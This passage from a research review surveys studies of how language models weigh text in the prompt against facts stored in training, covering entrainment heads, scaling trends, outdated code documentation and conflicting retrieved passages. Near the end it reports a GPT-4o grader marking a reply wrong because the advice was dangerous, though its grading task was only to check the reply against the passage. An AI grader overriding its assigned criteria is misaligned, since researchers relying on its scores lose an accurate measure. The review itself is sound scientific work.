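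Recalling a fact therefore seems to need more of the network than copying an answer from a passage does. But the 70% figure probably overstates the difference, because a model that has lost a fact no longer has to override it when copying.

Larger models also rely less on literal copying, at least when learning a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which encode the task that the examples demonstrate, such as translating into French. In a model with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally. In models with more than 1 billion, switching off induction heads that were not also function-vector heads did no more harm than switching off random heads. Many function-vector heads are induction heads early in training. These tests used ten examples per prompt, so they don't show that larger models copy less from a single factual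 passage.

### Words that gain merely by appearing

The smallest Pythia model's answers about Poland may have depended simply on "London" appearing in the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) use the term *contextual entrainment* for this effect, in which a word becomes more likely just because it has appeared. When they put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before an unrelated question, that word's score as a possible answer rose. Distracting words that normally had a probability between 0.001% and 0.1% could become 10 to 100 times more likely. Unlike copying by an induction head, this effect doesn't require a repeated pattern.

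Even so, the gain depends partly on meaning. False statements caused larger gains than true ones, and related text sometimes helped. Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but its top answers included "Spanish" after a sentence about the Russian language in Russia.

Niu and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the heads responsible and identified between 3% and 11% of its 1,024 heads, depending on the kind of fact. For capitals, they identified 36. Naming a different country's capital in the prompt raised that city's average rank among possible answers from 1,757 to 38. With the 36 heads turned off, the city's average rank rose only from 1,707 to 1,290. They noticed no difference between smaller and larger models, but the models they compared, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 2 13B, differed in size by less than a factor of ten.

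### A scaling law with two directions

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested a wider range: seven models from Cerebras-GPT, a family released by the chip company Cerebras in 2023, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured how much a piece of context changes the logit of a word t:

Δ(t) = logit(t | context and question) − logit(t | question)

Kukreja and colleagues used four types of context and more than four million prompts on many kinds of fact. For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", for example, the right next word is "Berlin", but the context contains a distractor. They fitted the shifts in the distractor's logit to a power law, E(N) = aNᵇ, where N is the number of parameters, a sets the overall level, and b gives the trend. A negative b means the shift shrinks as models grow.

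| Context (distractor last) | Type | Shift, 111M | Shift, 13B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.330 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.135 |
| Dolphins are mammals. | Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.091 |
| Telescope. | Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.217 |

The largest model has about 117 times as many parameters as the smallest. For counterfactual context, the law predicts a 4.8-fold fall across that range (117^−0.33 ≈ 0.21), and the measured fall was 4.2-fold. For random words, it predicts a 2.8-fold rise, and the measured rise was 2.4-fold. In terms of odds, a false statement multiplied the distractor's odds against an unchanged word by about 16,000 in the smallest model and by 10 in the largest. A random word's odds rose about 2.3-fold in the smallest model and 7-fold in the largest.

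In six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the four exponents were −0.258, −0.089, +0.078 and +0.156, with the same signs as in the Cerebras models. The larger Cerebras models were trained on more text, but all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount, so the trends don't depend on larger models having more training text.

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring irrelevant words. Their table of logits supports the first claim better than the second. With a false statement in the prompt, the smallest Cerebras model favored the wrong answer by an average of 5.53 logits, while the largest favored the right one by 1.03. With a random word in the prompt instead, the right answer's lead over that word also grew, from 5.54 logits in the smallest model to 8.24 in the largest. Adding a word such as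 "Telescope" to the prompt affects the larger model more, but that model is still less likely to choose it over the right answer, "Berlin", because its preference for "Berlin" was much stronger to begin with.

The counterfactual shift shrinks with model size partly because the false answer starts with a higher logit in larger models. Without any context, its average logit rose from 3.65 in the smallest Cerebras model to 6.19 in the largest, perhaps because larger models associate Munich more strongly with Germany. This rise accounts for about a third of the shift's fall from 9.69 to 2.30. The rest comes from larger models giving the false answer a lower logit when the statement is present. The paper says that distractors show no consistent trend without context, which does not fit these numbers.

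The curves for the Cerebras models also flatten at the largest sizes. From 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, the law predicts that the counterfactual shift will fall by about 40% and the random shift will rise by about 40%. The measured changes were a fall of 7% and a rise of 12%. Pythia's trends continued to its largest model, so the flattening may be specific to the Cerebras family. It is still a reason not to extend the law to models hundreds of times larger.

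### One process or two

Kukreja and colleagues propose that the opposite signs come from two processes, both of which strengthen with model size. One copies whatever appeared in the prompt, and the other filters out claims that conflict with stored knowledge. A random word contains no claim, so only the copying process acts on it.

This is plausible, but they inferred it from outputs and, as they acknowledge, did not trace any heads or circuits. The four types of context also differ in wording as well as meaning. "The capital of Germany is Munich" repeats the opening of the question word for word, which is what an induction head needs, while "Telescope" repeats nothing. When Dotsinski and colleagues changed the repeated sentence into a question, the false word's logit dropped markedly. Testing the filtering account would require varying a statement's wording and truth separately at every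 model size.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the work to newer and larger models. They measured how much putting a sentence in the prompt raises the average log-probability of its tokens when that sentence is scored as the answer. Across 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the effect generally fell with size. For statements of opinion, it fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one, where the prompt still made each token about 28 times as likely on average.

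For false statements, however, the effect grew slightly with size. This happened when the prompt said "Tokyo is part of France" and then asked which country Tokyo is in. Kukreja and colleagues' strongest result was the opposite, but one study scores a whole sentence and the other a single word. A larger model may also assign the false sentence a lower probability to begin with, which leaves more room for the probability to rise. Neither study tests this explanation, and until one does, the steep fall in older models is weak evidence about current ones.

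Sentences on the prompt's topic but not in the prompt gained more in larger models, roughly 0.8 to 1.0 at the largest sizes compared with 0.4 to 0.6 at the smallest. Liu and Chu take this to mean that small models respond more to the words themselves and large models more to the topic and style. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding on function-vector heads, though the evidence here also comes from outputs.

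Post-training made a large difference at a fixed size. The table gives the accuracy of answers that the models wrote themselves.

| Model | No context | True statement about another subject | False statement about the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |

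Adding a true but unrelated sentence lowered the score of Llama's base version by 35 points and that of its instruct version by 6. Kukreja and colleagues tested only base models, so their numbers probably overstate how much an unrelated sentence lowers a chatbot's score.

Recent searches for the heads behind entrainment suggest that different kinds of fact partly share a mechanism. Liu and Chu found that 2% to 4% of heads recur across many kinds of fact, and switching these off cut entrainment by almost half, from 2.02 to 1.11. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points without context and rose by 3.8 points with a distracting sentence. Switching off a separate set of heads for each kind of fact removed nearly all the entrainment, but lowered accuracy without context by 6.8 points.

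Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, reached a similar result in Llama 3.1 8B with prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They searched for heads separately in 19 kinds of relation and then in a mixture of all 19. Switching off the 80 heads from the mixed search restored the right answer's lead over the distractor about as well as switching off sets chosen for one relation. Heads found in only a few searches had almost no effect. Sets chosen for one relation still worked best on that relation, so some specialization remains.

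Both searches located much of the copying, but only in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nobody has yet compared these heads across small and large models to see whether they grow stronger with size or whether a separate filter develops alongside them.

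## Passages that contradict stored facts: the trend across model sizes

Studies of models' answers cover a much wider range of model sizes than studies of their attention heads. When a passage contradicts a fact that a model has learned, larger models usually keep to the learned fact more often than smaller ones do. But there are large exceptions, and in tests with computer code the trend is reversed.

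### Early results from fine-tuned models

Longpre and colleagues reported the trend in 2021, with models now far out of date. They fine-tuned (trained further on a single task) four sizes of Google's T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, to answer the searches in Natural Questions. Each training question came with one passage search software had retrieved. In the test, the passage contained a substitute answer. On questions from fine-tuning, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% in the smallest model to at least 50% in the largest. The same happened on new questions whose answers had appeared in fine-tuning.

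Much of this memory came from fine-tuning. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on the fine-tuning questions but only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. The 11-billion-parameter model had a higher ratio even on unfamiliar answers, but the steep part of the trend mainly reflects larger models memorizing more of the answers they were fine-tuned on.

The ratio also depended on the quality of the search results. It rose when Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often, and fell when every training passage contained the answer. If a training passage lacks the answer, the model can get the question right only by drawing on its weights, so training on poor search results rewards it for ignoring passages. Larger models can store more answers and may learn to ignore passages more easily, in which case part of the size trend in T5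 came from poor search results.

A model that could only select words from the passage almost never gave the stored answer. But on questions it had answered correctly before the edit, it selected something other than the substitute at least 15% of the time. The memorization ratio leaves these errors out.

More training removed most of the problem. The model could already use passages, but its first round of training had not taught it to. Longpre and colleagues replaced the answers in some of the training passages and trained the model to give the replacements. These edited examples amounted to about a quarter of the original training set. The ratio on the fine-tuning questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on a separate set of news questions. However, accuracy on the fine-tuning questions themselves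 fell from 70.9% to 64.9%.

### Common facts and rare ones

Models not fine-tuned on questions show a similar trend. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested GPT-2 and Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They paired 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland and London, and checked whether each written answer contained the country's real capital or the one in the prompt.

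Larger models gave the true, stored capital more often. Yu and colleagues counted how often each country was named in the Pile, the collection of 210 million documents on which Pythia was trained. The models gave the true capital more often for countries that were named more often. The increase with model size began with the most frequently named countries and reached rarer ones as the models grew.

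A well-known false capital such as Beijing displaced the true answer less often than an obscure one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Longpre and colleagues had found the reverse with people's names. On familiar questions, T5 gave the substitute name more often when it was famous. One possible reason for the difference is that Beijing is strongly associated with China, while a famous person could be the answer to many questions.

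Yu and colleagues also found one attention head in Pythia 1.4B that promoted stored capitals. When they reversed and slightly weakened its output, answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, stored answers fell from 43% to 4%, and the effect of a country's frequency disappeared. So in this model, frequency seems to have worked mainly by strengthening recall, not by changing how the model processed the false statement. The same adjustment failed on other kinds of fact, which fits later evidence that heads don't have one fixed function.

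### A replication with 31 models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment in 2026 on models of up to 32 billion parameters, with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They also tested the five other relations for which they had measured recall.

A rank correlation summarizes the trend. It is +1 if sorting the models by size also sorts them by how often they give the stored answer, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Over all relations and models, it was +0.53. It was weakest for official languages (+0.43) and capitals (+0.48), and strongest for book authors and company founders (both +0.81), followed by athletes' sports (+0.80) and headquarters (+0.77).

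This pattern is a first sign that stored knowledge explains much of the trend. Models above about 1.4 billion parameters could name at least 85% of capitals and official languages when the prompt didn't contradict the answer, so increasing model size further added little knowledge. Small models could name hardly any authors or founders, so larger models had much more room to improve.

Model families differ widely, which the averages do not show. The table gives the share of prompts about capitals on which each model kept the stored answer, averaged over ten groups of countries.

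| Family | Stored answers, by model size |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5% (124M), 7% (355M), 13% (774M), 31% (1.5B) |
| Pythia | 3% (160M), 10% (410M), 15% (1B), 39% (1.4B), 64% (2.8B), 34% (6.9B), 44% (12B) |
| Ministral-3, base | 30% (3B), 43% (8B), 67% (14B) |
| Qwen3, base | 14% (0.6B), 13% (1.7B), 21% (4B), 23% (8B), 28% (14B) |
| Qwen3, post-trained | 3% (0.6B), 4% (1.7B), 12% (4B), 29% (8B), 1% (14B), 12% (32B) |

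In Pythia, the share of cases in which the model kept the stored capital rose to 64% at 2.8 billion parameters and then fell by almost half. Yu and colleagues' largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, so their experiment stopped at the peak. Among the post-trained Qwen3 models, the share rose up to 8 billion parameters and fell sharply at 14 billion. Two base models of the same size can also differ more than a small and a large model from one family. At 14 billion parameters, Ministral-3 kept the stored capital in 67% of cases and Qwen3 in 28%.

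Other relations also have exceptions. On company headquarters, larger Pythia models gave the stored answer less often (correlation −0.56). On official languages, the correlation was negative in all three versions of Ministral-3, but each version comes in only three sizes, so one model out of order changes the figure a lot. The positive trend is real in this collection, but the 31 models are not independent, because many share training data or are versions of the same network. The reported significance levels therefore probably make the trend look more certain than it is. In Or's test of the older Qwen2.5 models, up to 72 billion parameters, reliance on stored answers rose only between the two largest sizes.

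In 17 of the 31 models, the stored answer was clearly more frequent when the country's name was more common. Pythia 12B kept the real capital in 11% of cases for the tenth of countries with the rarest names and in 75% for the tenth with the most common names. In the post-trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, this effect disappeared.

Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. Qwen3's very large training set may have fixed even rare capitals in its weights, or the researchers' measure of frequency, which came from a general list of word counts, may not match the text Alibaba trained the model on. For Qwen3-14B, the explanation may be simpler. It gave the stored answer in at most 2.4% of cases for any group of countries, so frequency could make almost no difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base version of the same model gave the stored capital in about a quarter of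 cases, and equally often for the rarest and the most common countries.

### Wording and repetition

All the shares in the table come from the question-and-answer wording. The 95-point swing in Qwen3-14B when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" was the largest that Fouilhé and colleagues found, but others came close, including Qwen3-32B, which went from 2.1% stored answers to 95.2%. Even the neutral ending "The capital of Poland is" raised Qwen3-14B's share of stored answers to 71%. The largest Qwen3 models can therefore look like some of the most compliant or some of the most resistant in the study, depending on the wording. The four GPT-2 models moved by only 7 to 16 points between wordings.

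A phrase like "of course" may signal that common knowledge is about to follow, in which case it is reasonable for a model's answer to change. The effects of other changes to the prompt are harder to justify. Pythia 2.8B accepted the false capital 29% of the time when the prompt stated it once. When the prompt stated it twice in a row, Pythia models of every size accepted it 85% to 97% of the time. Placing a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia 2.8B's acceptance to 93%, but the same paragraph lowered acceptance by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. A coherent passage that elaborated on the false claim raised acceptance in all 31 models.

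### Code and outdated documentation

A more practical version of the conflict occurs in programming. Software libraries change, so a model may have learned thousands of examples of a function that now works differently. The user supplies the new documentation and expects the model to follow it.

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested facts and code on the same three Llama 3 models. For facts, they contradicted each model's answers to 30 questions about capitals and 30 about Olympic gold medalists, with 29 false statements per question. For code, they had the model solve a programming problem in Python, then told it that a function or operator in its solution had been removed from the language and asked for the program again. In one version, they also named a replacement function. The table shows how often each model's new answer followed the prompt.

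| Statement in the prompt | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false capital | 47.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| A false gold medalist | 100% | 95.2% | 76.7% |
| A function no longer exists | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| A function has a new replacement | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| An operator no longer exists | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |

The larger models followed the prompt less on facts and more on code. The likely reason is that a model can follow a prompt that gives a false capital by copying a word, but when the prompt says a function has been removed, it has to find another way to solve the problem. The smallest model wrote a correct program without the removed function in 1.3% of cases, compared with 14.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

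Models of every size still mostly followed their stored habits. The largest model kept using the removed function in 83% of cases. When the prompt named a replacement, the model used both the old and new functions in another 14%, so the change affected its output without fully replacing the old habit. The statements were also false of real Python, which is some reason for a model with accurate stored facts not to follow them.

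Real updates avoid that objection. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes made to eight Python libraries since December 2023, after the training cutoffs of the 11 models they tested. The prompt described each change and included the official documentation. Changes to existing functions, such as a renamed or reordered argument, were the hardest. On these, DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models, at least partly adopted the update in 71.9% of cases at 1.3 billion parameters, 82.0% at 6.7 billion and 90.6% at 33 billion.

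Code that adopts an update may still crash. Ashik and colleagues report the share of working programs only among those that adopted the change, but their counts can also be used to calculate how often, across all 128 modified functions, a model adopted the change and the program ran. For DeepSeek-Coder, this share was 45% for the smallest model, 60% at 6.7 billion parameters and 62% for the largest. For Meta's CodeLlama, it was 53% at 7 billion, 13% at 13 billion and 50% at 34 billion. The researchers ran the largest models at reduced numerical precision to fit them on their hardware, which may have made them less accurate.

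*Quantification du conflit entre mémoire paramétrique et mémoire contextuelle*, a 2026 French study by De Bosschere, Lyonnais and colleagues, tested newer models and distinguished failure to follow the documentation from failure to solve the problem. The researchers invented a new version of NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, in which every function had a slightly different name. In one variant np.mean became np.mean_v2, and in the other np.Mean. Six Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, had up to ten attempts at each of 159 problems. The researchers ran each program with the renamed library, then restored the old names in the program and ran it with the real one. A program that worked only in the second test solved the problem but ignored the documentation.

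With the ordinary library, success rose from 15% in the smallest model to 81% in the largest. When the documentation explained the renaming rule, the smallest model lost 89.8% of its successes. The loss shrank with each increase in model size, to 7.0% at 27 billion parameters, then rose to 8.5% at 35 billion. Unlike the others, the largest model uses only part of its network for each token, so its parameter count isn't strictly comparable with theirs.

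Ordinary documentation lists functions without announcing a general rule. When De Bosschere and colleagues supplied only the new names and arguments, the models lost far more. From the smallest model to the largest, the losses were 100%, 66%, 43%, 77%, 52% and 55%, with no clear order. But these figures mix the two kinds of renaming unevenly. The result for the 27-billion-parameter model comes only from the "_v2" names, and the result for the 35-billion-parameter model comes only from the capitalized names. The losses follow a steady trend when only the capitalized names are counted.

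| Qwen3.5 model | Problems tested | Worked with new names | Worked only with old names | Old names as share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 157 | 2 | 19 | 90% |
| 4B | 153 | 9 | 38 | 81% |
| 9B | 146 | 21 | 32 | 60% |
| 35B | 90 | 32 | 21 | 40% |

The last column is similar to a memorization ratio, and it falls with size. This trend is the opposite of the one for capitals, although the counts are small and the largest model attempted little more than half of the problems. One reason may be that the prompt included an explicit instruction to comply with the new documentation, whereas the capitals tests included no instruction to believe the false statement. Larger models may be better at following such an instruction.

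Stating the rule helped even more than size did. Programs that worked only with the old names made up at most 2% of any model's results when the rule was stated. Without it, the 35-billion-parameter model still wrote such programs for almost a quarter of the problems with capitalized names.

### Knowing more facts or trusting passages less

A larger model could give more stored answers because it has stored more facts, because it has stored them more strongly, or because it gives less weight to passages in general. A rise in stored answers therefore does not by itself show that larger models rely less on supplied text overall.

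Fouilhé and colleagues tested Qwen3 base models, including ones with 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. The smaller of these two recalled 28% of facts when nothing contradicted them and accepted 89% of false statements. The larger recalled 64% and accepted 40%. By this rough comparison, learning more facts can't explain all of the drop in acceptance, because acceptance fell by 49 points while recall rose by only 36.

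Suppose that both models accepted every false statement about facts they did not know, and let f be the share they accepted about facts they did know. Then

0.72 + 0.28 × f = 0.89 for the small model, so f ≈ 0.61

0.36 + 0.64 × f = 0.40 for the large model, so f ≈ 0.06

If f had stayed at 0.61, the large model would have accepted about 75% of the false statements. Extra knowledge alone would therefore account for about 14 of the 49 points, and the other 35 require the model to stick to known facts more often, both old and new. This estimate is crude because models sometimes give a third answer, and their ability to recall a fact can depend on how the question is worded. But it suggests that the increase in known facts explains less than half of the change in this family.

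In Pythia, by contrast, the largest model recalled far more facts than the smallest but also gave the false answer from the prompt more often (81% against 71%). The smallest model probably often gave neither answer, so a larger model could give the stored answer more often without giving the prompt's answer less often. Above 2.8 billion parameters, larger Pythia models gave the stored capital less often. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this fall, since all the models in that range can recall most capitals.

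The explanation with the least support is that larger models give less weight to any text in the prompt. If they did, they should also resist statements about unfamiliar subjects, but in experiments by Du and colleagues the gap between real and invented names widened with size, so the resistance was concentrated on familiar subjects. Within Pythia 6.9B, answers also tended to be less susceptible to context the more often a name and its answer had appeared close together in training, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Bae and colleagues' largest model rejected nearly every false capital but accepted three quarters of the false gold medalists. The effect of repetition is also evidence against this explanation, since repeating a sentence should have little effect on a model that gives the prompt little weight.

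Distrust of the prompt may explain some of the results for gold medalists. Acceptance of the prompt's statement fell from 100% in the smallest Llama model to 76.7% in the largest, and a return to stored answers accounts for only 9 of those 23 points. For the other 14, the largest model gave an answer that matched neither the prompt nor its own earlier reply, which could mean that it doubted the statement but had no firm answer of its own.

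To settle the question, an experiment would have to contradict facts that a small and a large model already hold with equal confidence. If the larger model still accepted fewer of the contradictions, it would be giving the passages less weight. None of these studies matched facts in that way.

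## Why the same model follows one passage and rejects another

Two studies of knowledge conflicts reached opposite conclusions. Longpre and colleagues found that models often gave an answer memorized in training instead of the one in the passage. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models, including GPT-4, almost always adopted the passage's answer. The second group tested newer and larger models but also wrote its passages differently, and either change could explain the different findings.

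*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, divides such experiments into three situations. In the first, the model gets one document and a question. In the second, the model's stored answer also competes with the document, for instance because the model gave that answer earlier in the conversation. In the third, the instructions name the source to use. Jeripity Venkata expects the quality of the document to matter most in the first situation, how well the model knows the fact in the second, and the instruction in the third.

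### The same false sentence in four prompts

To test this, Jeripity Venkata made 9,970 calls to five models, using factual questions from PopQA, a set built from the Wikidata database. Many are about who directed a film or wrote a book. The "document" was a single sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer. The first two columns cover 450 questions, and the last two cover 100 of the same kind.

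| Model | One document | After the model's own answer | "Use only the document" | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

Each figure is the share of cases in which the model gave the false answer. The last two columns appear to leave out replies that matched neither answer.

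The first column is hard to reconcile with a general claim that strong models tend to keep their own answers. GPT-5.5 answered the most questions correctly of the five models when given no document, yet it accepted nearly every false sentence. Its score without a document was 62%, and DeepSeek V3's was only 40%, so many of the false sentences contradicted a wrong answer or a guess. That explains little of the commercial models' behavior, however. In another version, the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer before giving the false sentence. GPT-5.5 then switched in 98% of cases, whether its own answer had been right or wrong. Llama 4 Maverick switched in 83% of cases when it had been wrong and 57% when it had been right.

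A false claim about who directed a film is also easier to believe than a false claim about the capital of Poland, so these rates may not hold for better-known facts. Some of Llama's refusals were sensible, such as its rejection of a sentence that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

For the second column, the software inserted the model's answer into the conversation as its previous turn, then added a message saying that a new source disagreed and giving the false sentence. GPT-5.5 now resisted more often, mainly on well-known subjects. It accepted 94.6% of the false sentences about the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 71.0% of those about the third with the most. Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%, while Gemini's hardly changed. DeepSeek's overall figure is low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer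 in a quarter of its replies. It kept its own answer in only about a fifth of cases. Unlike the single-document prompt, the new message announced a disagreement, and some of the extra resistance may come from that warning rather than from the model's earlier answer.

Instructions had by far the largest effect. All five models used only the document when told to. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports similar compliance with such an instruction, from 95.0% to 99.0% across eight models. When the prompt instead told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 went from accepting almost every false sentence to rejecting almost every one. Llama and DeepSeek followed this instruction much less closely. A test with only one of these prompts could therefore have ranked GPT-5.5 as either the most compliant of the five models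 or the most resistant, depending on the prompt.

### Edited passages and fluent ones

Xie and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 with two kinds of false passage. For the first kind, they replaced a name in existing text, as Longpre and colleagues had done. One altered sentence called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there. The models, especially the three commercial ones, often kept their stored answers. For the second kind, ChatGPT wrote a new passage supporting a false answer. One passage called Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and described the royal palace there. The researchers discarded passages that did not clearly support their answer, and questions on which a model did not stick to its own answer.

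With two fluent false passages in the prompt, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. Google's PaLM 2 had the highest ratio of the eight models, at 15.8%. So the same models that appeared to reject edited text usually followed fluent text.

Coherence is one likely reason, because swapping a name in a passage leaves clues, such as the Washington Monument, that don't fit the new name. But the fluent passages also gave reasons for the false answer, which has a separate effect. When ChatGPT had one passage supporting its stored answer and one opposing it, it chose the opposing answer in 56.7% of cases. That fell to 18.8% after the researchers cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer. Cutting the supporting passage down in the same way had almost no effect.

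*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes the whole disagreement between the studies by Longpre and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues to coherence, but it overstates the gap. It says that models ignored the passage about 47% of the time in the first study and about 4% in the second. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) lists the first study's result as 17% original answers and 47% substitutes, so 47% seems to be the share of answers that followed the passage. Longpre and colleagues had also fine-tuned their models on search results that often lacked the answer. The new experiments in *Three Regimes* used only one-sentence documents, so they don't test coherence.

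### When there are several documents

Real searches often return documents that contradict each other. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) had people check Google's top ten results for about 1,500 questions with a single correct answer. For about a quarter of the questions, the results supported more than one answer.

Models give up a stored answer much less often when one of the passages supports it. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4's memorization ratio was 65.4% with one passage on each side, compared with 8.9% when both passages opposed its answer. They call this confirmation bias. But with one passage on each side, ChatGPT slightly favored the opposing passage (43.0%), as did the smaller of two Vicuna models (45.9%). With two passages on each side, all eight models favored their stored answer, with ratios of 54% to 76%.

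The order of the passages could matter more than their content. Llama2-7B kept its stored answer 33.3% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 82.8% when it came last. GPT-4's two figures differed by less than two percentage points.

Chen and colleagues asked how the number of passages affects reliance on memory. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system that is built on one size of Google's T5 and can take in 100 passages at once. Once the system was trained, they replaced the right answer in every retrieved passage with another name.

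| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% |

In the last row, a system trained on 100 passages and then given only one almost never fell back on memory. One passage was therefore enough to displace stored answers, which contradicts the explanation in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that more passages displace more of them. The difference was in the training. The retrieved text contained the right answer for 48.5% of questions with one passage and 88.7% with 100. This fits what Longpre and colleagues found about training on poor search results.

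When passages disagreed, the system's answer depended on both how many passages supported each answer and how relevant they were. When Chen and colleagues changed a random half of the passages that contained the answer, the system gave the original answer in 52% of cases and the substitute in 25%. Changing a random quarter altered about 8% of answers, while changing the quarter that ranked highest for relevance altered about 30%. The system evidently drew on a few passages and neglected the rest, so counting the passages on each side would not have predicted its answer well.

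### Plausible claims and what the task requires

The instructions in the experiments so far either left the choice of source open or named one. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, varied the task more finely. They collected questions with at least two defensible answers, such as what caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, and found out which answer each model favored. A genuine passage for the other answer served as the plausible conflict. For the implausible one, GPT-4o rewrote a passage so that, for example, the grooves came from an alien dance party. The models then had to do one of several things:

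- copy out the sentence that answers the question;
- answer from the passage alone;
- answer from their own knowledge and ignore the passage;
- give both the passage's answer and their own.

Conflict between a passage and the model's knowledge made little difference when the task was to copy from the passage. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with what it knew. When it had to answer from its own knowledge, plausible conflicting passages cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%, while absurd ones cut it only to 71.8%. The model is therefore more likely to reject an absurd passage, even when the task is to follow it.

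For the fall to 33.7%, "correct" meant the answer the model had favored earlier, although the rival answer was defensible too. A model that switched disobeyed the instruction but may have had good evidence for doing so, so the fall is not simply a loss of truthfulness.

The 31-point drop also seems inconsistent with the perfect compliance in the table of five models, probably because the documents behind the table stated the answer in almost the same words as the question, while Sun and colleagues used passages that needed interpretation and questions with four answer choices. They report that conflict hurt every model on the passage-only task, but their appendix shows Mistral-7B scoring 45% with agreeing passages and 58% with plausible conflicting ones, so the effect may be less general than they conclude.

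More text supporting the passage moved models toward it, whether or not the task called for that. Adding an explanation raised Mistral-7B's score from 57.5% to 71.5% on the passage-only task and lowered it from 15.3% to 7.6% on the own-knowledge task. Repeating the passage worked about as well on passage-only tasks. In another task, models had to report the answers from two conflicting passages. Repeating the passage that contradicted the model's own knowledge raised the share of errors that gave only that passage's answer from 23.1% to 48.1%.

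Plausibility still affects whether recent models follow a passage that contradicts facts they know. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health. Every model had already answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time. When given an encyclopedia-style article that argued for a wrong option, the models chose that option in most cases. They resisted most on FaithEval, an older test with openly absurd claims.

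Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a document that contained a false claim. Nearly all responses flagged the claim when the document was least plausible, but only about a quarter did when it was most plausible. The models therefore warned least often about the errors that would be hardest for users to notice. The models rated plausibility themselves, so the ratings may not match an expert's judgment.

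### Models that grade other models

Stored knowledge can also distort the scores in these studies, because researchers often use one model to grade another's answers. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of two people on 50 answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each person.

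One disagreement involved a passage that recommended treating a toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the expected answer from the passage was yes. A model replied in line with the passage, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though its task as grader was to check the reply against the passage. Fifty answers are too few to say how often this happens.

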